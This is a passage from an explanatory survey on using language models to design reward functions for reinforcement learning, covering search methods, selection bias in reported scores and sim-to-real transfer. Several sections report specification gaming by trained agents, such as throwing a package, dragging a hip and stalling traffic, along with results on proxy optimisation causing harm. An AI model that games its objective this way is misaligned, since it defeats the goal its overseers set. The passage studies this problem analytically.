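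In their method, ORSO, each machine is a candidate reward with its own agent. A coin is a short slice of training, about a hundredth of a full run, and the payout is the agent's score on the task metric afterwards. Unlike a slot machine, the agent learns, so its payouts change. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes K reward functions. The program tests each one briefly with a random policy and replaces any that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
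2. Each reward function gets a new agent.
3. A selection rule picks one agent, which trains for another slice.
4. The program measures that agent on the task metric and updates its estimates.
5. Once an agent has had a full run's worth of training, GPT-4 writes a new set. Half of it revises the best reward so far, and half starts from scratch. A later set can end sooner if all its agents fall too far behind the previous best.

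The selection rule that worked best balances the candidates' regret. An agent's regret is the gap between the best achievable score and its own, added up over its slices. The rule assumes that candidate i has a total regret of dᵢ√nᵢ after nᵢ slices, where dᵢ is an estimate that starts at the same low value for every candidate. It always trains the candidate for which dᵢ√nᵢ is smallest, and after each slice it checks whether another candidate j satisfies

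averageᵢ + dᵢ/√nᵢ + mᵢ < averageⱼ − mⱼ

The averages are mean scores over each candidate's slices so far, and m is a margin of error that shrinks with more slices. If dᵢ is correct, the best achievable score can't be higher than the left side. If a rival has already averaged more than the left side, dᵢ must be too small, so the rule doubles it.

For example, suppose A and B have each had four slices and both estimates are 1. A has averaged 0.9 and B 0.2, with margins of 0.05. For B, the left side is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.75, which is less than A's 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The rule therefore doubles B's estimate to 2, which raises its assumed regret from 2 to 4. A's assumed regret is still 2, so A trains until it has had 16 slices and their assumed regrets are equal. B then gets another slice. If B fails the test again, its estimate rises to 4 and its assumed regret to 4√5, and A has to reach 80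 slices before B gets its next one. The rule never drops B completely, because B may improve late in training.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's total regret exceeds

6d∗√(n∗ + 1) + 5c√((n∗ + 1) ln(K ln T/δ))

Here n∗ is the number of slices the best candidate has had, d∗ is its true regret coefficient, T is the total number of slices, and c is a constant. Apart from a logarithm that grows very slowly, the limit rises with the square root of n∗. A candidate that always trails by the same amount adds the same regret with every slice, so its number of slices can also grow no faster than the square root of n∗. If the best candidate gets 100 times as many slices, the limit on a poor candidate's slices rises about tenfold.

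The proof assumes that one candidate has the highest cumulative score after any given number of slices and that its average keeps rising. This rules out a reward that starts behind another and later overtakes it, the case that makes early stopping risky. ORSO may still handle such a reward well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. No selection rule can help if all K candidates are bad.

### What ORSO saved

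Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, which were balancing a pole, balancing a ball, running on four legs, running on two, and turning an object with each of two robot hands. They gave it a budget equivalent to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs and sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions. With the largest budget, ORSO's average task score was 56% higher than that of a search that trained every candidate to the end. With a budget of at least ten runs, ORSO also did better on average than the benchmark's human-written rewards.

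ORSO on one graphics processor took about as long to match the human-written rewards as the ordinary search spread over up to eight. These times are estimates based on the average time for one round of training updates, not the measured length of complete searches.

Some of this advantage probably comes from the check for broken programs, which the Eureka baseline lacked. The simple rule of training each candidate for a few slices and then committing to the best one also did much better than training them all to the end, although it did worse than balancing regret.

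The rules differed most clearly on the 96 rewards for Ant. A budget of 15 full runs, divided evenly, gives each candidate about 16 slices, while the ordinary search could have tested only 15 candidates. Across five attempts, regret balancing chose three different rewards, which ranked first, fifth and eighth when Zhang and colleagues fully tested all 96 in 480 training runs. The greedier rules did not beat the human-written reward on average.

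Early stopping, like evolutionary search, works best with a metric that gives partial credit. If success is all or nothing and no agent succeeds in its first slices of training, the rule can only divide the budget evenly among them.

### Sharing experience between candidates

Changing the reward function doesn't change how the environment works. If a robot arm pushes a cube to the left, the cube ends up in the same place under every candidate reward function, and only the reward for that step differs. *LaRes*, a 2025 method, uses this to let several agents learn from the same experience. Each agent has its own reward function, but they all store their steps in a shared memory, along with the reward every function gives each step. When the language model rewrites a function, the program recalculates that function's rewards for the old steps, so the new candidate has data to learn from immediately.

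LaRes also uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent collects the next data. This method draws a plausible score for each agent, given the evidence so far, and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few trials has a wide range of plausible scores, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. LaRes achieved better final results than strong baselines and needed less experience. It requires an algorithm that can learn from other agents' behaviour, such as SAC or Q-learning. PPO, which most Eureka experiments use, learns from its own recent behaviour and can't reuse a shared memory in this way.

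Another option is to reuse the trained agent. In *Efficient Language-Instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025), the agent for each new candidate reward starts from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. The random part keeps the agent able to learn new behaviour, and short trial runs determine the proportions of the blend. The paper reports an average normalised improvement of 95.3% with less data. However, a candidate's score then depends partly on what its agent inherited. For example, a reward that improves a robot that can already walk might never teach an untrained one to walk.

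Warm starts also did less well in a wider test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices across up to three search methods and nine tasks, and starting from the best earlier policy was not among the four that clearly helped. One of those four needs no extra training. The program saves copies of the agent during the run and evaluates the copy that collected the most reward under the candidate reward function, instead of the final copy. This way, an agent that gets worse near the end of training doesn't make its candidate reward look bad.

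### Rejecting candidates without training

A search can skip some training runs by testing new reward functions on recorded attempts. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a method that trains an agent on the first reward function and stores some of its successful and failed attempts. When the language model revises the function, CARD recalculates the rewards for these attempts. If the successes don't usually score higher than the failures, CARD sends the model details of the mismatch instead of training an agent. It compares average reward per step rather than total reward because successful attempts often end early and have less time to collect reward.

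CARD made one query to the language model and two revisions, so it needed at most three training runs. In the same experiments, Eureka made 96 queries and used 663,000 tokens per task, while CARD used about 14,000. CARD matched or beat the expert-written reward on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that CARD did worse than methods with ten times as many environment steps, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

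The test on recordings can wrongly pass or reject a reward. A sparse reward passes perfectly, although an agent may learn nothing from it. A reward of −1 per step until the goal is a sensible way to encourage speed, but it fails the test. With γ = 0.99, its discounted sum divided by the number of steps is about −0.91 for a success that takes 20 steps and −0.63 for a failure that lasts 100, so the failure scores higher. The test also needs at least one recorded success, which may not be available for the hardest tasks.

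*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid wasted training runs by comparing the candidate reward functions themselves. Its method, URDP, asks the model for several reward functions and counts how many contain each term. The uncertainty of a term is 1 minus this share. If 12 of 16 functions reward closeness to a handle, that term has an uncertainty of 0.25, and a term that appears in only one has an uncertainty of about 0.94. URDP discards any function with the same terms as another, because the two would differ only in their weights, which it tunes separately.

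URDP tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores, as the weight search of Faust and colleagues does. This addresses a weakness of Eureka's language model. When Eureka's results got worse from one round to the next, the language model had usually changed only the weights, not the terms.

URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best result, but the savings varied:

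| Tasks | Eureka, runs | URDP, runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 68.7 | 39.5 | 42% |
| Two-handed tasks | 80.1 | 57.8 | 28% |
| ManiSkill2 robot-arm tasks | 98.7 | 32.3 | 67% |

Agreement between samples doesn't prove that a term is good, and Yang and colleagues found that rare terms were often new ideas that improved the agents. They say URDP therefore gives unusual functions extra tuning. But the published pseudocode divides the number of tuning steps by the uncertainty, which would give unusual functions fewer steps, so this line is worth checking when rebuilding the method.

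### Learning more from each failure

A failed training run produces a curve for each reward term and sometimes error messages, but most searches stop using this information once the candidate has lost. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, September 2026) found that, in a tree search across seven two-handed tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. Their scores could still influence which branch the search tried next, but the language model never received information about why they had failed.

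ARBO gives the language model a folder of files instead of a fixed prompt. The training program records every candidate reward function there, including its code, score, curves and errors. The model can search these records with ordinary file commands but can't change them or start a training run. It also keeps notes on what went wrong and what to try next. In each round, it selects relevant files to read, then writes any number of new candidates.

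Only one rule is fixed in advance. The model must start new designs for the first five rounds, and for longer if nothing has worked. It then improves the best candidate. After 20 rounds in a row without progress, it must try new designs again for up to five rounds. Without this rule, the model might keep refining a reward that could not be improved further.

Li, Tan and Wang compared ARBO with Eureka, three of Eureka's successors, and ShinkaEvolve, a general system that evolves programs with a language model. Every method used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and up to 128 candidates on each of ten two-handed tasks.

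| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 |
| Eureka | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 |
| REvolve | 0.655 |
| R∗ | 0.640 |
| Sparse reward, no search | 0.014 |

ARBO came first on seven tasks and second on the other three. In each of three difficulty groups, it had a higher average after 64 candidates than any other method had after 128. Almost 60% of its lead over Eureka came from two tasks, block stacking and object pick-and-place. The two methods tied on cup swinging.

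The benefit was largest where a score alone gave little information. In a simulated power grid, most of the other methods never found a reward that kept the grid running for a full four-week test, while ARBO's best reward did so in more of the 16 tests than any other method's. On traffic lights, where the agents receive feedback on delays at every step, all the methods ended with nearly the same performance. Removing the stored records of earlier runs hurt ARBO's performance more than removing the model's own notes on them.

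To do this, ARBO has the model read more, using about 199,000 tokens per candidate, almost 27 times as many as Eureka. The extra reading is worthwhile when the next training run takes an hour, but less so for a task like CartPole, where training is quick. The model also has to be good enough to use the records. ARBO gained almost nothing with MiniMax-Text-01, which does not reason before answering, and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B also did poorly, particularly on manipulation tasks.

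### Why the rankings disagree

RF-Agent, REvolve and R∗ all did worse than Eureka here, which is surprising because each was meant to improve on it. The developers of the winning method chose the set-up, which may partly explain this. They had to rebuild R∗ from its description because no official code existed, and they counted some unfinished searches at the score reached so far. Each candidate had one training run, all with the same random seed, and the table reports the best score found during the search, which tends to be inflated. Eureka wrote four candidates per round instead of its original 16, but the experiments with different arrangements suggest that this matters little.

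*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reached a different ranking a month later. It gave nearly every method 40 training runs per search and used a stronger language model, Claude Opus 5. REvolve, which came second to last among the searches in the ARBO comparison, was the strongest of six published methods on three of four groups of tasks. The other five were too close together to rank reliably. The two studies used different tasks, models and budgets, so neither refutes the other, but a newer or more elaborate search clearly doesn't guarantee a better result.

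The same researchers then built their own method, ERA-S, by making simple changes to an existing one, and it outranked REvolve with the same number of training runs, 40. That count excludes the runs used to design ERA-S. To find the right changes, the researchers tried 24 versions on four tasks, mostly with 24 to 30 training runs per search and at least three searches per experiment, which comes to several thousand runs. A team that adopts the finished method doesn't have to repeat them, but one that tunes a search for its own task should count its tuning runs too.

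## How far can the result of an automatic search be trusted?

An automatic search ends with one reward function and the score of an agent trained on it. Before using the same method on a new task, people need to know whether a second search would find an equally good reward. If they want to reuse the reward itself, they need to know whether it still works with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and with another algorithm, robot or environment. Each of these needs its own test, because a reward can pass one and fail the others.

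### Ten searches for the same task

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran every search ten times and published the average as well as the best result. Their system, LEARN-Opt, also needs less from people than Eureka does. It receives no task metric and no source code, only a written description of the robot or machine and a sentence stating the goal. A search works as follows:

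1. A language model lists the state and action variables in the description and writes eight reward functions that use them. A program checks that each one runs and returns the right kind of output, and sends faulty ones back for repair.
2. The system trains an agent on each reward function and records the agent's test behaviour in a table with a named column for each variable.
3. The language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. It then turns the metric into Python code and writes a second function that ranks the agents by it. The two functions together form an analyser, and the system builds three of them.
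4. Each analyser picks its favourite candidate, and the majority decides.
5. The model receives the winning code with its metric values and writes eight new versions. This continues for five rounds with the same three analysers.

The vote guards against a single analyser settling on a useless metric. Cardenoso and Caarls tested it on 150 sets of finished candidates by checking how often it agreed with a human-written metric. Agreement improved with up to three analysers and then levelled off. Giving each analyser more metrics reduced agreement.

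LEARN-Opt was compared with Eureka on five simulated tasks, with both using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Eureka received the human-written metrics. All training during the searches used one seed. The winning reward function from each search was then used to train agents again with that seed and four new ones, and these agents were scored on the human-written metrics. The table gives results for the four new seeds, with the standard deviation across the ten searches after the ± sign.

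| Task and measure | Human reward | Eureka, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 ± 0.56 | 5.59 ± 1.2 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 ± 0.30 | 0.75 ± 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 ± 2.17 | 5.30 ± 2.50 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
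| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 ± 1.19 | 4.46 ± 0.52 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Franka Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

With both systems, the average result was worse than the human-written reward on all five tasks. Each result was the winner of a complete search, although Cardenoso and Caarls call it a "candidate" when they say that the average candidate fails. A user who ran a single search could therefore expect to get a worse reward than the one that came with the simulator. The best of ten searches beat the human reward on four of the five tasks with either system, but ten searches take at least 400 training runs.

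Picking the best of ten reward functions also requires a metric. Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-written metrics, so their fully automatic system relied on people at the last step. A user without a metric would need another way to choose among the ten, most of which would probably be mediocre.

Part of the variation came from the metrics that LEARN-Opt generated. When it used the human-written metrics during the search instead, its average speed on Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Of the other three tasks, two improved little and CartPole got worse. Even with the human-written metrics, the average result did not beat the human reward on any task.

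Other language models, including versions of Gemini and Qwen, showed the same pattern, and nearly all their averages were below that of the human reward. The models all date from 2025, and stronger ones may vary less from search to search.

### Differences between rewards and differences between training runs

Ten searches can end with ten different scores because the rewards differ in quality or because training involves luck. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) separates the two:

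variance of the scores = variance between the rewards' average scores + average variance between training runs on the same reward

Estimating how much results vary because of the reward function, and how much because of luck in training, requires several reward functions and several training runs on each. The paper used five reward functions with five runs each. In small grid games, the results suggested that differences between rewards mattered most, while in simulated bodies with continuous movements, training luck mattered most. Asking a language model to revise the reward reduces the differences between rewards, so it helps in the grid games but does little about training luck.

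In the LEARN-Opt results for Ant, the scores of agents trained on the best reward with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.42. An average over four seeds is therefore uncertain by about 0.42 ÷ √4 = 0.21. The standard deviation between the ten searches was much larger, at 2.50, so their rewards must have differed in quality. On Franka Cabinet, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.35 for the best reward, which makes a four-seed average uncertain by about 0.18. The standard deviation between the ten searches was also 0.18, so much of the apparent difference between their rewards may be luck.

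The same problem occurs when the agents are language models. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three training runs for each of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning. On one measure of behaviour, the runs rewarded for accuracy scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the runs rewarded for faithfulness scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness reward has the higher average, but a researcher who ran each reward only once could have found the opposite.

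### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates that were lucky. Suppose that all the candidates in a search are equally good, with a true success rate of 0.50, and that training luck adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The winner will still appear to be better than 0.50:

| Number of candidates | Average lead of the winner, in standard deviations | Apparent success rate |
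|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 0.80 |

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner usually is better than average, though by less than its score suggests. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ and luck has one of σ, and both are normal, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

When τ and σ are both 0.10, the best of 16 candidates appears to be 0.25 above the average but is really about 0.125 above it, because half of its apparent lead is luck.

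Training every candidate five times and averaging the scores would cut the variance from luck to a fifth. The winner would then appear to be 0.19 above the average, and 0.16 of that would be real. The search would pick better rewards, but it would need 80 training runs instead of 16. A team that only wants an unbiased score for its winner can retrain that one reward five times with new seeds. The new scores play no part in choosing the winner, so luck doesn't inflate them on average.

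In the LEARN-Opt experiments, winning rewards could score much lower with new seeds than with the seed used in the search. In the version that searched with human-written metrics, the average speed of the ten winning rewards on Ant fell from 8.12 to 7.01. The average fell from 5.33 to 4.53 on the humanoid and from 0.38 to 0.16 on Franka Cabinet. Eureka's rewards, however, did better with the new seeds on three of the five tasks. All ten searches for a task shared one seed, so an unusually good or bad seed would have shifted all the results together.

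Whether the drop matters depends on whether the team wants a good policy or a good reward function, a distinction that Cardenoso and Caarls draw. An agent that became good through a lucky training run is still good, and its owner can save it and never train again. But someone who publishes the reward function is claiming that it will also work for other people's agents, which will not have the same luck.

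### Which papers retrained the winner?

Ma, Liang and colleagues trained new agents with Eureka's final rewards, so the reported scores don't include a lucky training run from the search. Two other choices can still inflate the results. Their headline scores use the best of five searches for each task, and the score for each training run is the highest among ten saved copies of the agent. They chose among saved copies in the same way for every reward, so the comparison with human rewards is fair in that respect. They also capped each task's score at three times the human score before calculating the average improvement of 52%, which limits how much a single task, such as Franka Cabinet, could distort the average.

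Wu and colleagues report that their system STRIDE outperforms Eureka by about 250% on running humanoids, but their score is the maximum over five training runs. A reward that usually fails can still score well this way. If a reward works in one training run out of five on average, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of working at least once in five runs and getting the same score as a reward that always works.

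| Method | Training behind the reported score | Remaining choice that can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Five new runs of the final reward | Best of five searches, and best of ten saved copies in each run |
| STRIDE | Five runs | Highest of the five |
| LEARN-Opt | Four new seeds | Best of ten searches, chosen on the same four seeds; the average is also given |
| ARBO | The single run made during the search | Best of up to 128 candidates |

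The bias also occurs outside language models, since Zheng and colleagues reported the best settings for each Atari game. When two automatic methods are compared with equal budgets, some of the inflation cancels out, but only if both methods produce equally noisy candidates. It does not cancel out when an automatic method is compared with a single human-written reward.

### A new learner, body or simulator

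Retraining with new seeds keeps the algorithm and the environment the same. Booth and colleagues found near-zero rank correlations in Hungry-Thirsty, which suggests that changing the algorithm or the environment could completely reorder the candidate rewards. Few teams that search for rewards test this.

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) used a vision-language model to design rewards for simulated bodies moved by muscles. It then took rewards designed for walking on flat ground and used them on other terrain without revising them. On rough ground, the distance covered fell from 2.76 to 2.41 metres. With an injured body, the transferred reward did slightly better than the comparison. A reward for pouring from a bottle also worked with a different learning algorithm. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few tasks, and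 success with one other algorithm doesn't show that the reward would still rank above the other candidates under that algorithm.

Rerunning the search in a new setting is an easier test than reusing a reward it has already found. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran Eureka again in a different simulator, MuJoCo. Its new reward produced a humanoid speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward. This shows that the search procedure doesn't depend on one simulator, but not that a reward found in one simulator would work in the other.

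### From the simulator to a real robot

The hardest test of transfer so far is a real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used Eureka to write a reward for a small four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second. Its three terms rewarded forward speed, smooth actions and little rotation. Agents trained on this reward ran at 1.83 metres per second in simulation, but their speed on the real robot was 0.

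The agents had learned to run with three feet and the hip dragging along the ground, which the simulator allowed. The real robot fell forward as soon as it started. Running more seeds in the simulator would not have revealed this problem, because the results there were consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

The researchers then added safety instructions to the task description. They asked for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints kept within their limits. The language model wrote a reward with five terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, and multiplied them together instead of adding them. The height term is

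exp(−5 × distance from the target height)

A torso 20 centimetres too low reduces the entire reward, including the part earned by speed, to 37% of what it would otherwise be. If the terms were added instead of multiplied, the agent could make up for a low torso by running faster.

| Reward | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 | 0.0 |
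| With safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |

A search that chose between these rewards by simulated speed would have picked the one that fails outside the simulator, because the score was accurate for the simulator but didn't measure what the robot needed in the real world.

Better results on the robot also required changes to the simulator. In domain randomisation, engineers vary physical quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength during training, so that the agent learns to cope with errors in the simulation. *DrEureka* first changes one quantity at a time to find the range in which the trained agent still works. The language model then chooses which quantities to vary and by how much. It produced 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers tested agents trained with each set on the robot.

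| Real-robot task | Human design | Average of the 16 | Best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, speed (m/s) | 1.32 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand (radians in 20 seconds) | 3.24 | 4.67 | 9.39 |

Since the researchers picked the best set by its results on the robot, the averages are the fairer comparison. For running, the difference between the best and average sets is small. In the cube task, the best set turned the cube almost three times as far as the human design did, but the average set turned it only 1.4 times as far. The average set also held on to the cube for only 16.3 of the 20 seconds, while the human design never dropped it. A team that wanted the best set's result would have to try all 16 sets on its own robot.

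Ma and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward to copy. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, although the simulator treated the soft ball as rigid. People still supplied useful knowledge in the prompt for this task, which specified the unsafe movements to penalise and roughly how small the weight on the motor forces should be.

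### What people have already tuned

Before anyone searches for a reward, the designers of a benchmark have usually made the rest of the task learnable. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) call this work environment shaping, which includes deciding what the agent observes, what its actions control, where it starts and when an attempt ends. They argue that automating the reward alone still leaves most of the work to people.

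One study measured how much human design choices matter by removing them one at a time from standard tasks. The humanoid's score fell from 7,554 to 5,237, a loss of 31%, when a sparse reward replaced the hand-written one. It fell to 0 when the agent received the simulator's raw state instead of selected observations, and to 67 when the agent's actions set the motor forces directly. An automatic method that matches the human reward on this task therefore still relies on people's choices of observations and actions, which affect the score more than the reward does.

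Park and colleagues also used Eureka to make some of the other choices for a task in which a four-legged robot has to move as commanded. The human design scored 0.973, where 1 is a perfect score.

| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

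Eureka could design any one part when people had designed the others, but designing two together was much harder. This evidence comes from one robot and a GPT-4 model from 2024. The joint searches also tried only 80 candidates, the same number as the separate searches, although they had far more possibilities to cover. A current model that tried more candidates might do much better.

*DrEureka* partly answers the objection, since it automates the choice of physics settings as well as the reward. It fixes the reward first to avoid the difficulty of designing both at once. Park and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will always work. They simulated a search that changed one part of the environment at a time and always took the best available option. In each of three tasks, the search could get stuck in designs that no single change would improve, even though changing two to four parts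 together would have produced a better one.

The objection matters more to someone starting with a new robot than to an engineer who already has a working environment and lacks only a reward, because benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well reward search works when the observations and actions are still poor. Human choices are not always the best ones either. A robot hand that had to turn an object scored more than three times as high when Park and colleagues replaced the varied training goals with a single one.

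### Checks that would make a result believable

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, still lists selection bias as an unsolved problem and transfer as a topic for future research. It ranks the evidence for a reward in five levels, from weakest to strongest: the output has the right format, the code runs, the terms mean what the task requires, agents trained on the reward behave well, and the reward's structure guarantees some property. A potential function can reach the highest level, while the only evidence for a much more elaborate program may be that it runs.

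New seeds are the cheapest way to strengthen the evidence about behaviour. The researchers should retrain both the winner and the human-written reward with seeds that played no part in the search, and publish the average of all their searches alongside the best. The number of runs depends on the noise. On Franka Cabinet, LEARN-Opt's best reward scored 0.52 and the human one 0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 for each. With n seeds per reward, the uncertainty of the difference is

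0.35 × √(2/n)

With four seeds per reward, the uncertainty in the difference between the two rewards is 0.25, which is larger than the difference. Making the difference twice as large as its uncertainty would take about 38 seeds per reward. On Ant, where training is less noisy and the difference was larger, four seeds were nearly enough to compare two rewards fairly, but not if one of them had already been picked as the best of ten.

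Researchers can test whether a searched reward has overfitted to the algorithm used in the search by training agents on both that reward and the human-written one with a second algorithm. If only the searched reward does badly, it has probably overfitted. If both do badly, the second algorithm is probably unsuited to the task.

The third check is to score the result with a task metric that the search never used. LEARN-Opt's main results pass this check because the system selected rewards with its own metrics and the researchers scored them with others. For the running robot, the metric could have been how much of the time only its feet touched the ground. That would have revealed the dragging hip in the simulator, before anyone put the robot on the track.

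These checks take less compute than the search. Researchers need 40 new training runs to test the winning reward and the human reward ten times each with two algorithms, half as many as a single Eureka search with 80 candidates. The held-out metric needs no extra training, since they can compute it from the same agents.

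## Who decides what the search should aim for?

Scoring a finished agent on a second metric can reveal faults that the first one missed, but somebody has to write the second metric too. Genetic programming, meta-gradients and language-model searches all depend on someone's choice of metric. Cardenoso and Caarls's system writes its own metrics, but they still give it a goal in words.

### Why a stronger search needs a better metric

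Suppose a robot has to deliver a package, and F is the share of attempts in which the package reaches its target. Most good candidate rewards teach the robot to push the package, which works 80% of the time. One candidate in 50 teaches it to throw the package, which always works. With these invented numbers, a person who tries four rewards has an 8% chance of finding one for throwing, while a search with 128 candidates has a 92% chance. If the search finds a throwing reward, it will select it because that reward has the highest score.

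Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested a similar effect by strengthening the agents instead of the search. They wrote nine faulty objectives for four environments and trained agents of different sizes on them. In one environment, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so it never arrived. This can earn a higher reward than merging. For example, if ten cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, their average speed is 27.3, compared with 25 if all eleven drive at 25.

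With five of the nine objectives, stronger agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of these cases their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues chose the objectives to be faulty, so this proportion is weak evidence of how common such faults are. One objective, in the game Riverraid, turned out to be harmless. It rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents also got higher game scores because they survived long enough to pass more checkpoints.

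*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal, usually improves the real goal at first and then makes it worse once the two diverge. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves an extreme version, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless people have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that a suitable proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An imperfect metric that is useful in a small search can therefore become harmful as the search grows.

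A search protects against faults in the candidate rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that, across 20 robot-hand tasks, 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's gave agents high reward even though they failed the task. Such candidates have a low success rate, so the search can discard them. But if the success rate counts some failures as successes, a candidate that exploits this flaw gets a high score and the search selects it.

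### A delivery that counted as a success

Lee and colleagues found a real case like the invented one. In a simulated task, a humanoid robot has to move a package to a target location. They wrote an instruction for the robot to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the target. Eureka received the same instruction, but it selected and revised rewards using only numbers. Its robot threw the package, which counted as a success because the benchmark checks only where the package ends up.

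The paper's own method, the Reward Design Agent, had a similar problem at first. Within two rounds, its robot delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning its torso against the box. A model that rated how well recordings of the robot matched the instruction gave it only 0.30 out of 1.

Throwing the package may not matter if it holds clothes, but it is a fault if it holds glasses, and the success rate is the same in both cases. Somebody has to decide that the condition of the contents matters and include it in the metric or the instruction.

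### When a metric is easier to state than a reward

The usual reply is that people can recognise success even when they don't know how to reward progress towards it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that it is often easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it. One of Lee and colleagues' tasks, in which a robot arm has to pick up a charger and plug it in, supports this reply. The benchmark needs only one line of code to check for success, which it defines as the charger being within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its final position. A dense reward, however, has to guide the arm through reaching, gripping, lifting, aligning and inserting, and only the Reward Design Agent found one that solved the task.

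The reply holds when the final state contains everything people care about and a program can measure it. Even then, one condition may not be enough. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A better specification would also require the red block to be upright and lined up with the blue one.

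The reply is weaker when it matters how the agent reaches the final state, or how it treats others on the way. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* illustrates this with racing. Lap time is a good metric for a car alone on a track, but when there are other cars the driver should also race fairly, which people can recognise but struggle to put into a formula. The proposals below are meant mainly for tasks of this kind.

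### Asking people which behaviour is better

Hazra and colleagues replace the formula with people's judgement. Their system, REvolve, evolves rewards for self-driving cars and uses human feedback on the resulting behaviour to decide which rewards to keep. Good driving is hard to quantify, and a person can prefer one driver to another without being able to say how many seconds a smooth turn is worth. Later comparisons of REvolve with other searches scored it on success rates, so they provide little evidence of how well it captures such preferences.

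The preferences have to become scores before they can serve as fitness. A common method uses the same formula as R∗'s critics. If people prefer driver A to driver B three times out of four, A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

The remaining human work grows with the search. Comparing every pair in a batch of 16 agents takes 120 judgements, so five batches take 600, or five hours at half a minute per judgement. People also judge only what they see, so a car that crashes once in a thousand trips looks just as safe in a short video as one that never crashes.

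In the Gran Turismo system, GPT-4.1 does most of this work. It receives video and driving data for every pair of agents in a batch and picks the better agent in each pair. A person then watches only the winner and writes comments for the next round. The system also stores GPT-4.1's preferences and uses them to screen new rewards before training. The screening score is a form of Kendall's tau, so a reward that agrees with 17 of 20 stored preferences and disagrees with the other 3 scores (17 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.7. The system trains agents only with the highest-scoring rewards.

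The searches produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time. One of the researchers gave all the human feedback, and the team carefully named and commented the variables available to the language model. The screening adds a new risk. If GPT-4.1 consistently misjudges some kind of good driving, the system will reject reward functions that encourage it before any agent has trained on them, and the person will never see the driving they would have produced.

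### Checking recordings against an instruction

The Reward Design Agent also uses a vision-language model, but asks it where the behaviour departs from a written instruction:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code and divides the task into subtasks.
2. It writes several reward functions, each with a term for every subtask, and the system trains an agent on each.
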